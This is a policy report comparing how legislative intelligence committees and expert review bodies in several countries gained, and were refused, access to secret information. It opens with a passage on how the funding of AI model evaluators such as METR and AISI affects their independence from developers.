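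Free credits create a milder form of the same dependence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from them. At list prices, the credits for the OpenAI investigation were worth about 5% of METR's 2025 budget. Without making any threat, a developer can reduce the number of tests an evaluator finishes by declining to raise a rate limit. OpenAI raised METR's limit tenfold, but it could have refused.

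Under a levy, developers would pay for audits, but a public body would collect the money and assign the work, so developers could not choose or reward their own auditors. American financial regulation offers a partial model, since fees on listed companies and brokers help fund the board that inspects their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, though they do not want it to replace auditors whom companies hire. The EU's Digital Services Act charges the largest platforms for their own supervision but caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar cap for AI could exempt a developer that makes a loss because it spends heavily on ever larger models. A levy based on computing or turnover would avoid this, but any levy would require legislation.

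State-funded overseers don't depend on the developer for money, but they are exposed to politics. President Trump's proposed budget for 2027 would cut funding for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, though Congress is likely to change the proposal significantly, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also prefer not to embarrass them. State-funded bodies can also receive company money. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project is separate from AISI's tests of OpenAI's models, so the pledge is not payment for an evaluation, but AISI could more easily defend its independence without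 it.

Philanthropy lets evaluators choose their own questions and turn down a developer's terms. It also lets a few donors decide which risks get attention, and those donors may hold shares in a developer or lose interest. METR reduces this risk by drawing on many donors as well as AISI and a European contract, so no single funder can easily silence it by withdrawing. Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave the non-profit research group $22.7 million in October 2026, nearly three times METR's entire 2025 budget. In July, Coefficient Giving had also given Epoch $600,000 for computing, which would last nine days at the rate METR's investigators used credits at OpenAI.

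## How did parliamentary intelligence committees gain access to secrets?

Parliamentary intelligence committees started out with less access than many AI evaluators have today. In the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada, legislators long depended on whatever ministers and agency heads chose to tell them, and most heard nothing. All four countries now have statutes that give a few legislators a claim to secret information. Scandal explains much of this change in the United States and Germany, but less of it in Britain and Canada, where governments mostly gave access when they wanted something from parliament.

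### The United States

Congress created the CIA in 1947 and left a handful of senior members to supervise it. The CIA's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history by its former inspector general L. Britt Snider, describes small, informal subcommittees that seldom met. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951. Usually nobody made a transcript, and members gave any notes back to the CIA for safekeeping. The agency's director kept the most sensitive matters for private talks with individual chairmen. Senator Leverett Saltonstall was the first member of Congress to hear of the U-2 spy plane, when the director, Allen Dulles, came to his house for cocktails in December 1955. The programme was then a year old, according to a book review that the CIA published.

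The CIA's overseers made so few requests that the agency rarely had to refuse one. Its legislative counsel recalled that the main problem was getting them to sit still and listen.

Early intelligence failures did not change this. The CIA failed to predict the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the invasion of South Korea in 1950. In 1953 and 1954, Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a permanent joint committee on intelligence with a professional staff. Dulles feared that support would grow, so he suggested that Saltonstall formally designate a CIA subcommittee and hold regular meetings. Saltonstall did so and told the Senate Rules Committee about the improvement. This small, voluntary concession stopped Mansfield's resolution.

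The arrangement failed in the 1970s. In 1973 the CIA's next director, William Colby, told four senior members about the "family jewels", an internal file on possibly illegal activities. Only one of them, Representative Lucien Nedzi, asked to read it, and he took no further action. In 1974 a congressman leaked testimony about the CIA's attempts to keep Salvador Allende from power in Chile. Congress responded with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required the president to approve covert actions and report them to six committees. Eight days before it became law, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The old subcommittees had kept so few records that they could not defend their work. In early 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4, and the House 286 to 120, to set up special investigative committees.

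#### The fight over documents

The Senate committee under Frank Church negotiated procedures with the CIA for handling the agency's documents. The committee and the agency argued over access, but the committee conducted more than 800 interviews in 15 months and released 14 volumes of hearings and reports.

Otis Pike, who took over the House committee in July 1975, rejected any conditions from the executive on how his committee would receive secrets, and claimed the power to declassify them himself (Haines, *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*, 1998). In September the committee asked the CIA for its reports on seven sets of events, including the 1973 Middle East war, by the next morning. Two days later it published part of a CIA summary that mentioned Egypt's "greater communications security". Officials objected because, they said, the phrase showed that the United States could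 monitor Egyptian communications. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had already leaked the same information to two journalists for a book.

President Ford then cut the committee off from all classified documents and forbade officials to testify. The committee had also subpoenaed records on the 1968 Tet offensive in Vietnam. Haines dates that subpoena to 12 September, the day of Ford's order, but the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, dates it to 10 September. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, Pike insisted that Congress had the right to classified information "without any strings attached" and threatened to go to court.

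The White House had good reason to avoid a court. *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes* (Unredacted, 2018) explains that precedents suggested a judge would enforce the subpoenas. A ruling against the president would have bound his successors, so leaving the law unclear was safer. On 26 September the two sides reached a deal in which Ford restored access and Pike accepted that the president would decide any future disputes over publication.

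The fight over documents continued after the settlement. In November the committee voted for three resolutions that could have led the House to find Kissinger in contempt for failing to comply with subpoenas. Ford wrote to Pike that the issue raised questions about the republic's ability to govern itself. In *The Politics of Executive Privilege*, Fisher covers contempt actions against Kissinger and five other cabinet officers between 1975 and 1981, and finds that the two branches compromised and Congress got access to the documents.

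Pike was less successful at publishing what he learned. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold his committee's report until the president certified that it was safe. Someone leaked it, and the *Village Voice* printed it. Haines, the CIA's own historian, blames much of the trouble on Pike's manner and his inexperienced staff. But the committee's staff director later said that the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department had been far more difficult than the CIA, so Pike's manner cannot explain all of it. Church's approach produced a more usable public record, but Pike showed that a legislature with subpoenas could force a president to bargain.

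#### A duty to inform

Both inquiries recommended permanent committees. The Senate created one in May 1976. The House, still resentful about the leak, waited until July 1977. Neither committee needed the president's signature, because each chamber can organise its own committees. Snider writes in *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers* that Congress had received relatively little intelligence before the two inquiries, which were the first to obtain it in large amounts.

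In 1980 Congress added a duty to keep the committees informed, and it rewrote that duty in 1991. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* now makes the president responsible for keeping both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The phrase came from the 1946 law on atomic energy, which had created the joint committee that Mansfield wanted to copy. The duty covers significant activities that an agency is still planning, and the president must also promptly report any illegal activities. The committees do not have to ask, which helps when they don't know an activity exists. But the law gives them no power to approve an activity before it starts.

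The same text says that nothing in the chapter allows anyone to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it with them would be an unauthorised disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* (2014) gives agency heads a parallel duty, but only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may inform the Gang of Eight instead of the full committees.

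The committees' main concession was to limit how many people received secrets. By 1980 the executive had to report covert actions to eight committees, and the new law cut the number to two. Each chamber must also maintain procedures to protect the secrets it receives.

### The United Kingdom

For most of the twentieth century, Britain's intelligence agencies worked without a statute. The government did not officially acknowledge MI6, the foreign intelligence service, until 1992. Pressure to change came partly from the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 1984 that British law did not regulate telephone tapping clearly enough. Parliament gave MI5, the domestic service, a legal basis in 1989, but the government rejected calls for a parliamentary committee.

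The government accepted an oversight committee five years later. UK Parliament's *Intelligence Services Act 1994* (1994) gave MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, a legal basis and created the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister chose its nine members after consulting the leader of the opposition. The committee reported to the prime minister, who could remove sensitive passages before Parliament saw the report. It could examine the agencies' spending, administration and policy, but the Act gave it no role in overseeing operations. It could ask an agency head for information, but he could refuse if he thought the information was sensitive and should not be disclosed.

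This change came after the Cold War, without a scandal like that of 1974 to force it. Ministers wanted a secure legal basis for the agencies' work, including a power to authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. A committee made it easier to ask Parliament for that power. The committee got regular contact with the agencies, but the people it oversaw still controlled most of the information it received.

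#### What changed in 2013

The UK's *Justice and Security Act 2013* made the Intelligence and Security Committee a committee of Parliament. Each House now appoints its own members, but only from the prime minister's nominees. The members choose their chair, and only a vote of a member's own House can remove that member during a parliament.

The bigger change was that an agency head can no longer refuse a request alone. The head must now give the committee the information it requests or tell it that a secretary of state has decided against disclosure. The committee can take evidence on oath, and under the Act, evidence that witnesses give in good faith cannot be used against them. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) also lists access to "primary material" held inside the agencies among the gains. Overseers who can read the original documents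 depend less on an agency's summary of them.

The committee also gained a limited power to examine operations. It can claim information about a particular operation if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and is of significant national interest, or if the prime minister asks the committee to look into it. Otherwise, the committee may consider only what the agencies or departments volunteer. If an operation that ended last year went wrong, but the prime minister does not consider the matter significant enough, the committee has no right to the file.

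The committee now reports to Parliament, but it must send each report to the prime minister first. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can require it to leave out anything that would harm the agencies' work. The report must say whether anything was left out.

#### Why the government agreed

The second part of the same Act shows much of the government's motive. It lets the government rely on secret evidence in civil cases, which the judge can see but the other side cannot. Former detainees at Guantánamo Bay had sued over Britain's alleged part in their mistreatment, and the government paid to settle in 2010. The next year the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not adopt such a procedure without Parliament's authority.

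Ministers therefore needed legislation that would make the agencies harder to challenge in open court, and stronger parliamentary oversight made that legislation easier to defend. The same law gave the committee access and reduced what some people suing the government could see.

The leaks by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, cannot have caused this reform, because the Act became law on 25 April 2013 and the first stories from his documents did not appear until June.

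### Germany

From the 1950s, West German chancellors informally briefed a few leading members of the parliamentary parties on intelligence. The chancellors decided what to tell them, much as Dulles did in Washington.

In 1977 the magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed that West Germany's domestic intelligence service had bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a nuclear industry manager whom it wrongly suspected of helping terrorists. In April 1978 parliament created a control commission by statute. The statute required the government to inform the commission about the services' general activities and especially important events, but let the government decide when, how and in how much detail. The commission had hardly any means of checking what it was told.

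A reform in 1999 renamed the commission the Parliamentary Control Panel and required the government to let it see files, hear from staff and visit the services. In 2009, parliament rewrote the law and added the panel to the constitution. Article 45d now requires the Bundestag, the lower house, to appoint a body to oversee federal intelligence. An ordinary majority can still change the panel's powers, but abolishing it would take a two-thirds majority in both houses.

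Under the 2009 law, the panel can demand files (in the original if necessary), stored data and entry to the services' premises. It can question the services' employees, who must answer completely and truthfully. Employees can also approach the panel on their own initiative. The panel therefore relies less on the head of a service's account of events. If the government and the panel disagree about their rights, either the government or two-thirds of the panel's members can take the dispute to the Federal Constitutional Court.

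Scandals also influenced this reform. Germany's foreign intelligence service had spied on journalists, and in 2006 a parliamentary inquiry began examining this and Germany's part in American renditions, the secret transfer of suspects between countries. In June 2009 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had wrongly withheld evidence from the inquiry. The ruling strengthened the case for the reform, which was already well advanced.

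After the Snowden leaks, a further law in 2016 gave the panel a permanent commissioner to investigate on its behalf. It passed alongside a new legal basis for the foreign service's surveillance. Scandal and bargaining both contributed to the change, because the leaks had exposed weak oversight and the government wanted clearer authority for the surveillance.

### Canada

Canada had a scandal and a detailed proposal for a committee more than 30 years before it created one. In the 1970s the national police's security service broke into offices, opened mail and burned down a barn to prevent a meeting. A commission of inquiry under Judge David McDonald recommended a joint parliamentary committee in 1981. In 1984 the government moved security intelligence to a new civilian agency and set up an expert body to review it, but did not give legislators access to secrets.

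Parliamentary committees and opposition members kept raising the idea. In November 2005 a Liberal government introduced a bill to create a committee, but the bill died when the government fell days later. The scandal over Maher Arar did not lead to a committee either. American officials had sent Arar, a Canadian, to Syria, where he was tortured, after Canadian police passed on inaccurate information about him. An inquiry into the case reported in 2006 and recommended stronger expert review, which the government did not introduce at the time.

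In Canada, the old idea of a committee of parliamentarians became an election promise as part of a bargain over new security powers. After two deadly attacks on soldiers in October 2014, the Conservative government proposed broad new powers in a bill known as C-51. The Liberals, then in opposition, voted for it but promised to add the committee if they won the next election. They won in October 2015 and introduced a bill to create the committee in June 2016. Parliament passed the bill a year later.

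Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians has up to 11 members from both houses. In a comparison by parliamentary researchers in four countries, Barker, Petrie and colleagues (2017) describe its remit as the policy, administration, finance and operations of the whole national security and intelligence community. Before the committee was created, only two agencies had dedicated expert reviewers who checked whether their activities were lawful. The committee's remit was also wider than that of its Australian counterpart, which is not allowed to review particular operations.

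The committee is entitled to any departmental information related to its mandate, with some exceptions. It can examine an ongoing operation unless the responsible minister decides that the review would harm national security. A minister can also refuse to provide certain sensitive information, and that refusal is final.

The committee's access came with major limits on its independence. Its members sit in Parliament, but it is not a committee of Parliament. The prime minister recommends the members, names the chair, and can order the committee to remove information from a report before Parliament sees it. Under the 2017 Act, members prosecuted for disclosing secrets also cannot defend themselves with parliamentary privilege, which normally protects what legislators say in Parliament.

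### Vetting and secrecy

Canada also vets the committee's members. The national police and the security service carry out the checks, but the Privy Council issues the clearance, according to *Vetting of the Members of Parliament* (2021), a guide from DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance. This separation matters because the committee oversees the security service, which could keep out a legislator it disliked if it controlled the whole process.

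Germany does not vet the members of its panel. They are elected representatives, and supporters of this approach think the executive should not decide which of them may oversee it. The law binds panel members to secrecy, even after they leave. DCAF adds that legislators in countries without vetting still need clearance to see classified material from another NATO or EU state. In the United States, members of the intelligence committees also need no clearance, but their staff do.

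Members of Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee are subject to the Official Secrets Act, and the prime minister's power to nominate them is a way of screening them. DCAF cites Britain's vetting agency as a model because the agency is separate from MI5, but DCAF does not list Britain among the countries that require vetting for legislators.

The usual argument for vetting is that agencies share more with people they trust. DCAF finds this plausible and warns that services may volunteer less to unvetted members, but it offers no measurements. Among these four countries, vetting did not guarantee a stronger legal right to information. Canada vets its members but lets ministers refuse certain information, while Germany does not vet its panel and gives it some of the broadest powers to inspect. Vetting may still lead agencies to volunteer more, but comparing statutes cannot show whether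 it does.

Countries differ more in who controls publication than in who controls membership. In the United States, either committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. In 2018 the House committee used this procedure to release a memo by its chairman, Devin Nunes, and President Trump did not object. Germany's panel can publish its assessment of an event if two-thirds of the members present agree, which usually requires support from both government and opposition. In Britain and Canada, the prime minister makes the final decision on what a report must leave out.

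### What each committee gained

The table applies the six parts of an access right to the present laws.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Two committees whose members Congress chooses, and cleared staff | Nine legislators, from the prime minister's nominees | Members whom the Bundestag elects, and a permanent commissioner | Up to 11 vetted legislators, on the prime minister's recommendation |
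| At what | All intelligence activities | Spending, administration, policy and some past operations | Files, data, premises and staff | Policy, spending, administration and operations, with exceptions |
| When | Without asking, including before significant activities | Mostly on request | Without asking for important events; otherwise on demand | On request; a minister can block review of an ongoing operation |
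| With what means | Subpoenas and a say over budgets | Evidence on oath | Inspections, and staff who must answer truthfully | A secretariat, but no power to compel witnesses |
| What they may say | The full chamber can overrule the president | Reports, after the prime minister's exclusions | Assessments, with a two-thirds majority | Reports, after the prime minister's exclusions |
| Who decides on refusal | Often nobody finally: the two branches bargain | A secretary of state | The government, but the Constitutional Court can review | A minister |

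The American committees gained most in timing, because the president must inform them without being asked. The German panel has the clearest right to enter the intelligence services' premises and question their staff. The British and Canadian committees gained most in what they may examine, but each country's prime minister still has considerable control over who sits on the committee and what it publishes.

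### Does it take a scandal?

Canada is the strongest evidence against the claim that only scandal produces access. Police misconduct led to a proposal for a committee in 1981, but neither that scandal nor the later Arar affair was enough to create one. Parliament did not pass a law until 2017, and the immediate causes were new security powers and an election.

The British case is less clear. No obvious scandal led to the creation of the 1994 committee. One did contribute to the 2013 reform, since the lawsuits that worried ministers arose from the detainees' allegations. This could fairly count as support for the scandal theory, but the allegations alone had not persuaded the government to widen the committee's powers. It did so when it needed Parliament to change the rules of the courts.

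Scandals do seem to get people to consider giving legislators access to secrets. McDonald's inquiry gave Canadian reformers a design they could use decades later, and the American investigations showed other countries that legislators could handle secrets. Whether a scandal leads directly to a law depends partly on whether legislators can act without the executive's support. Congress could create committees and issue subpoenas over a president's objections. In Britain and Canada, a government with a parliamentary majority can usually wait for a scandal to pass, so reformers have to tie access to something the government wants.

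The bargains also seem to have affected how independent the committees are. Congress and the Bundestag choose their own committee members, while the British and Canadian prime ministers kept a role in the selection. Four countries are too few to show that bargaining weakens independence. Britain and Canada also share a tradition of strong prime ministers, which may explain the similarity just as well.

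A legislature can use the same leverage without waiting for a crisis. Wills and Vermeulen (2011), in *Parliamentary Oversight of Security and Intelligence Agencies in the European Union*, pointed out that the Lisbon Treaty had given the European Parliament a chance to write oversight into new laws for Europol, the EU's police agency. Parliament had already done so in a draft law for Frontex, the border agency. Because these agencies needed legislation to operate, Parliament could ask for access before it agreed.

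## Where are intelligence committees refused information, and who sees it instead?

Governments refuse information even to the committees with the clearest rights to it, on four main grounds: a minister objects, the matter concerns an operation, the papers belong to the cabinet, or a foreign service supplied the information. In some of these cases an expert body sees the information instead, but in others nobody outside the government does.

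### A minister objects

In Britain, a secretary of state can stop an agency from giving information to the Intelligence and Security Committee on two grounds. One is that the information is sensitive and national security requires withholding it. The other is that the minister would properly refuse it to an ordinary select committee, for reasons that need not involve national security. The Justice and Security Act provides no appeal against this decision.

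One of the committee's largest inquiries ended because it was refused access to witnesses. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018) examined how British agencies dealt with people whom the United States and other countries detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee had received 30,000 original documents and had asked for 10,000 more. By July 2016 it wanted to question officers who had been on the ground. It asked for 23 witnesses from MI6 and planned to ask for about as many from MI5.

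The prime minister, Theresa May, ruled out anyone who had been junior at the time or who had been subject to civil or criminal proceedings. That left four people. They could not discuss specific operations or fill gaps in the timeline, and the committee could not quote them. In March 2017 May told the committee's chair that the offer was final. The committee decided it could not write a credible report on those terms, so it stopped and published what it had.

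The government argued that the law might not adequately protect officers who gave evidence, and that a parliamentary committee should not question people who had been junior when the events took place. It also cited the committee's memorandum of understanding with the prime minister, which refers to evidence from "senior officials". The objection to questioning junior officers has some merit, because a young officer in Afghanistan in 2002 did not set the policy, and it would be unfair to make one answer for it to politicians 14 years later.

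But the 2013 Act already protects witnesses from having their evidence used against them. Many of the officers had since reached senior rank. The Cabinet Secretary had also written in 2013 that the committee could hear from "other officials", without mentioning seniority. Neither reason explains why the four remaining witnesses could not talk about what they had seen.

Nobody could overrule the prime minister. In June 2018, Theresa May told Parliament in *PM Written Statement* that the committee had "concluded its work". A few days later, an MP asked in the Commons why the government had stopped it from finishing (Parallel Parliament, 2018). The government decided against a judge-led inquiry, which could have had the power to compel the witnesses. Dominic Grieve, the committee's chair, said such an inquiry would have been another chance for full transparency (Intelligence and Security Committee,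 *Statement in relation to Detention and Rendition*, 2019).

#### What the documents changed

The same committee, the Intelligence and Security Committee, had already investigated part of this subject in *Rendition* (2007). The committee called a rendition "extraordinary" if the purpose was to detain and interrogate someone outside the normal legal system and there was a real risk of torture or of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in any extraordinary rendition. The UK Government welcomed this finding as support for its own assurances.

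In 2018, with access to the original documents, the committee reached a very different conclusion. It found three cases in which MI6 or MI5 had paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition that others carried out, and it described these as extraordinary. In 28 cases the agencies had suggested or planned renditions, or agreed to ones that others proposed. In 22 they had supplied intelligence that made a rendition possible, and in 23 they had failed to act to prevent one. These figures cover all kinds of rendition in the years up to 2010, so only some of them directly contradict the earlier report.

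Zambia detained Martin Mubanga, who had British and Zambian nationality, in 2002. The prime minister's foreign policy adviser told British agencies that Mubanga must under no circumstances return to Britain, and MI5 raised no objection when the Americans asked for him. The agencies did not give the 2007 committee the full facts, and it concluded that they had played no part in his transfer to Guantánamo Bay.

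In two other cases, the agencies told the committee in 2007 that a rendition had taken place, but left out even the nationalities and the countries involved. The committee later wrote that its conclusions would have been significantly different with those details. If the agencies had openly refused to provide them, the committee would at least have known there was something to ask about.

The documents also revealed a pattern of American mistreatment, with 38 reported cases in 2002 alone by the committee's count. The agencies argued that the reports had looked like isolated incidents, which may have been true for the officer who wrote each one. The committee also found 232 cases up to 2010 in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to a foreign service after they knew or suspected mistreatment, or should have suspected it.

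The agencies deny that they deliberately withheld anything, and blame poor records. The case of Binyam Mohamed, a former British resident whom Pakistan detained in 2002, suggests that poor searches were also to blame. In 2008, when Mohamed's lawyers took the government to court, MI5 searched its databases for every mention of him and found three times as much material as his paper file had held. The material included telegrams showing that the Americans had deliberately deprived him of sleep before an MI5 officer interviewed him. MI5 had not found these telegrams for the committee's inquiry, and its head could offer no explanation except clerical error. In 2009 the committee complained to the prime minister that MI5 had searched more rigorously for the court than for the committee.

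The committee's 40,000 documents left some questions unanswered. In surveys in 2004, the agencies' staff had reported only 15 of 83 incidents of possible mistreatment, and the committee wanted to ask the officers why. In 2009, an MI5 officer recalled seeing an American soldier slap a detainee two years earlier, but nobody had recorded it at the time. Hearing from the missing witnesses might also have helped the agencies, since the committee said it might then have classified some cases differently.

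### The matter concerns an operation

The British committee can examine some past operations, but Section 29 of Australia's Intelligence Services Act 2001 bars the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security from reviewing any particular operation, whether past, current or planned. The Australian committee also may not review the agencies' sources, operational methods or priorities for gathering intelligence.

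A former officer known as Witness K alleged that Australia's foreign intelligence service bugged government offices in East Timor in 2004, while the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas beneath the sea between them. The allegation raised questions suited to a parliamentary committee, such as whether spies should help their government in a commercial negotiation with a much poorer neighbour. But Australia's parliamentary intelligence committee had no power to examine the operation, even years after it ended. In 2018 prosecutors charged Witness K and his lawyer, Bernard Collaery, with conspiring to reveal secrets. Witness K received a suspended sentence in 2021, and the government dropped the case against Collaery in 2022.

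Governments have a strong argument for withholding information about current operations from legislators. A leak can get an agent killed, and the risk grows with each person who knows. Legislators who hear of a plan in advance may also find it hard to criticise it afterwards. Neither reason justifies withholding the information permanently. Once an operation is over, the danger usually lies in particular details, such as an agent's name, which the agency could leave out.

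Only the Australian parliament can lift the bar on reviewing particular operations, by changing the law. An independent review in 2017 recommended letting the committee ask the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official, to investigate an operation and report back. The Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, extends the oversight of both the committee and the Inspector-General to all ten agencies in the country's intelligence community, but leaves the bar in place.

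### The papers belong to the cabinet

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians may examine operations, but section 14 of its Act gives it no right to see cabinet confidences. These include proposals to the cabinet, records of ministers' discussions, briefings for those discussions and draft bills. The committee reported that, during its review of foreign interference in Canadian politics, the government had withheld more than 1,000 documents, in whole or in part, on this ground.

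The government says ministers need to argue freely in private before they defend a decision together in public. If they expected legislators, including some from rival parties, to read the record of those discussions, they would write less down, and any later inquiry would have less to find.

But cabinet papers also show what ministers knew. In a review of foreign interference, a central question is whether officials warned ministers and how ministers responded. An overseer who can read the agencies' warnings but not the cabinet papers can judge the agencies far better than it can judge the government. The Canadian government could keep cabinet's discussions secret and still release the facts that officials presented, since a factual briefing does not reveal which minister argued for what.

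In Canada, no other body can see cabinet confidences in the parliamentary committee's place. The law governing NSIRA, the country's expert review agency for national security and intelligence, also excludes them, though it gives the agency a right to any other information that a department holds. Only the government can waive the secrecy.

Departments have also refused the Canadian committee information in ways that its Act does not allow. CTV News' *top secret security committee reports challenges accessing information from government* reports that the committee complained that some departments had selectively withheld information it had asked for. In several cases the committee later came across the information, sometimes in press reports based on documents that the same departments had released under the Access to Information Act. Journalists and citizens could therefore request and receive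 information that had been withheld from a committee with security clearance. The committee said it could not know what else the departments were withholding.

### A foreign service supplied the secret

Intelligence services share secrets with each other on the understanding that the recipient will not pass them on without consent. Under this "third-party rule", a government may refuse to show its own parliament what another country's service gave it. German law applies the rule to the Parliamentary Control Panel, which the government must inform only about material that the German services have the right to control.

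The leading case involves a separate committee that the Bundestag set up in 2014 to investigate the American National Security Agency (NSA) after the Snowden leaks. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had searched communications for the NSA using American lists of "selectors", such as telephone numbers and email addresses. The BND had rejected about 40,000 selectors, many because they targeted European governments or companies. The committee wanted to see the rejected selectors because they would show whom the Americans wanted to spy on, and the dates would show how long the BND had gone along with it.

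The government refused because the United States had not agreed. In 2015 it let one person, the retired federal judge Kurt Graulich, read the list instead. He reported to the committee, but its members could not compare his report with the list. The Left and Green groups in the Bundestag and two of the committee's members sued.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) ruled against them. The court found that the committee's right to collect evidence extended to the selector lists in principle, but that the government's interest in foreign and security policy outweighed it, for three reasons. First, Germany could not decide alone what to do with the lists, because it had promised the Americans confidentiality. Second, the government had reasonably judged that breaking this promise could damage the German services' ability to co-operate with others. Third, the government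 had answered the committee as precisely as it could by other means, including Graulich's report, so no area had entirely escaped oversight.

The court's reasoning is persuasive about the harm a breach could do. Germany depends on American warnings of terrorist attacks, and the NSA could respond to a leak by sharing less. The argument is weaker when the foreign service is under investigation. The committee existed to find out what the NSA had done in Germany, and the rule gave the US government a veto over some of the best evidence. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the committee, told DW that much of the BND's illegal conduct would "remain in the dark". The legal commentary *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG* (von Achenbach and Nešković, 2016) accused the court of diminishing parliament.

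A special reader is better than nothing, and can be a fair compromise if both sides trust the person chosen. In this case the government appointed Graulich, and the opposition objected. He also had to decide which questions mattered. A member who had spent a year on the inquiry might have recognised a name on the list that meant little to an outsider.

The G 10 Commission, a German expert body that approves surveillance intruding on private communications, also asked for the list but could not get it. It sent Graulich written questions in August 2015 and received reports in November 2015 and April 2016 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016). When the commission sued for the list, the Constitutional Court dismissed the case in its *Beschluss des Zweiten Senats vom 20. September 2016* (2016), ruling that the commission was not the kind of body that may bring such a dispute. The commission therefore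 could not enforce its request in that court, even though it had a duty to oversee surveillance.

### Expert bodies that may enter where legislators may not

Several countries divide oversight between legislators, who question policy and spending, and a small expert body, which goes into the services and checks what they do. The body's members are usually judges, lawyers or former officials, who do not stand for election and serve for longer than most legislators sit on a committee.

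| | Who they are | What they may see | Who hears the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark: Intelligence Oversight Board | Five members under a senior judge, appointed by the justice minister | The services' systems, which the board's staff search themselves | Ministers, and the public through annual reports |
| Netherlands: Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services | Experts whom the government appoints from parliament's nominations | All relevant files and systems, by direct login | Parliament and the public, with secret parts for ministers and a closed parliamentary committee |
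| Norway: EOS Committee | Seven people whom parliament elects, none of them sitting members | Archives, systems and premises, except some especially sensitive foreign intelligence material | Parliament, in unclassified reports |
| Australia: Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | One independent official with a staff | Operations, files, premises and witnesses under compulsion | Ministers, and the public through annual reports |

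In Australia, the Inspector-General can examine the operations that the law bars the parliamentary committee from reviewing. Legislators benefit only indirectly, because they know that somebody independent is looking but usually can't learn what she found. She is also mainly concerned with whether an operation was lawful and proper, whereas a legislator might ask whether it was wise.

Norway's arrangement comes closest to giving parliament its own inspectors. Parliament chooses the committee, whose decisions about what to inspect bind the services. A service that disagrees must still open the file, but it can record a protest, which the committee passes on to parliament. In Britain, by contrast, the overseer has to accept a refusal and complain about it. An exception for especially sensitive material, such as the identities of human sources, limits the Norwegian committee's power. The committee's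 reports are also unclassified, so parliament learns only what the public may know.

#### What direct access reveals

An overseer who requests files depends on the agency to find them. The agency decides which databases to search and which spellings of a name to try, and it may read the request narrowly. MI5's two searches for Binyam Mohamed show how much these choices can matter even when no one intends to deceive. An overseer with her own login can repeat the search with other terms and follow references from file to file.

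She can also draw her own random sample. If the agency picks the cases, it may show her only good ones. NSIRA used a random sample of 250 when it reviewed the information Canada's immigration department had passed to the security service, but it worked mainly from records the institutions supplied.

System logs record which officer looked up which person and when, so they can show that someone searched for a former partner or kept using a warrant after it expired. They may also show that an officer deleted a record. An overseer who asks for "all documents" on a subject is unlikely to discover any of this, because nobody writes a document about it.

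An overseer with direct access to a service's records can still miss important information. In August 2020 the Danish board announced that the country's foreign intelligence service had withheld important information from it and given it false information for years. The board could search the service's systems, but its investigation began with material from a whistleblower. The government suspended the service's head. In December 2021 a commission of judges found no grounds for the main allegations, and many of the details remain secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the board or the commission was right. Whichever was right, the board had not learned where to look from its access to the systems. Overseers also need to be able to question staff, because they cannot find what officers never wrote down by searching records, as in the case of the slapped detainee.

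### Staff and budgets

Overseers also need staff to read what they are allowed to see, and the British committee has lost many of its own. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the government agreed in 2013 on 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024–25 it had cut these to 9 posts and £1.425 million, not adjusted for inflation.

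The bodies that the committee oversees grew over the same period.

| | Around 2013 | In the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's own staff | 15.1 | 9 |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Homeland Security Group | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

The organisations the committee oversees now spend £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The committee's whole budget in 2024–25 was about 0.05% of that increase. The 2018 detainee report and its companion took 30,000 staff hours. Nine people, each working about 1,600 hours a year on nothing else, would need more than two years to do that much work.

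Expert bodies tend to have more staff. Australia's 2017 review recommended around 50 for the Inspector-General. In Canada, the committee of parliamentarians has a secretariat of about ten, while NSIRA has several times as many staff. These comparisons are rough because the jobs differ, and an inspector who samples warrants needs more staff than a committee that questions ministers. The Canadian secretariat still helped its committee finish two annual reports and two special reports in 2024–25 (Secretariat of the NSICOP, 2025).

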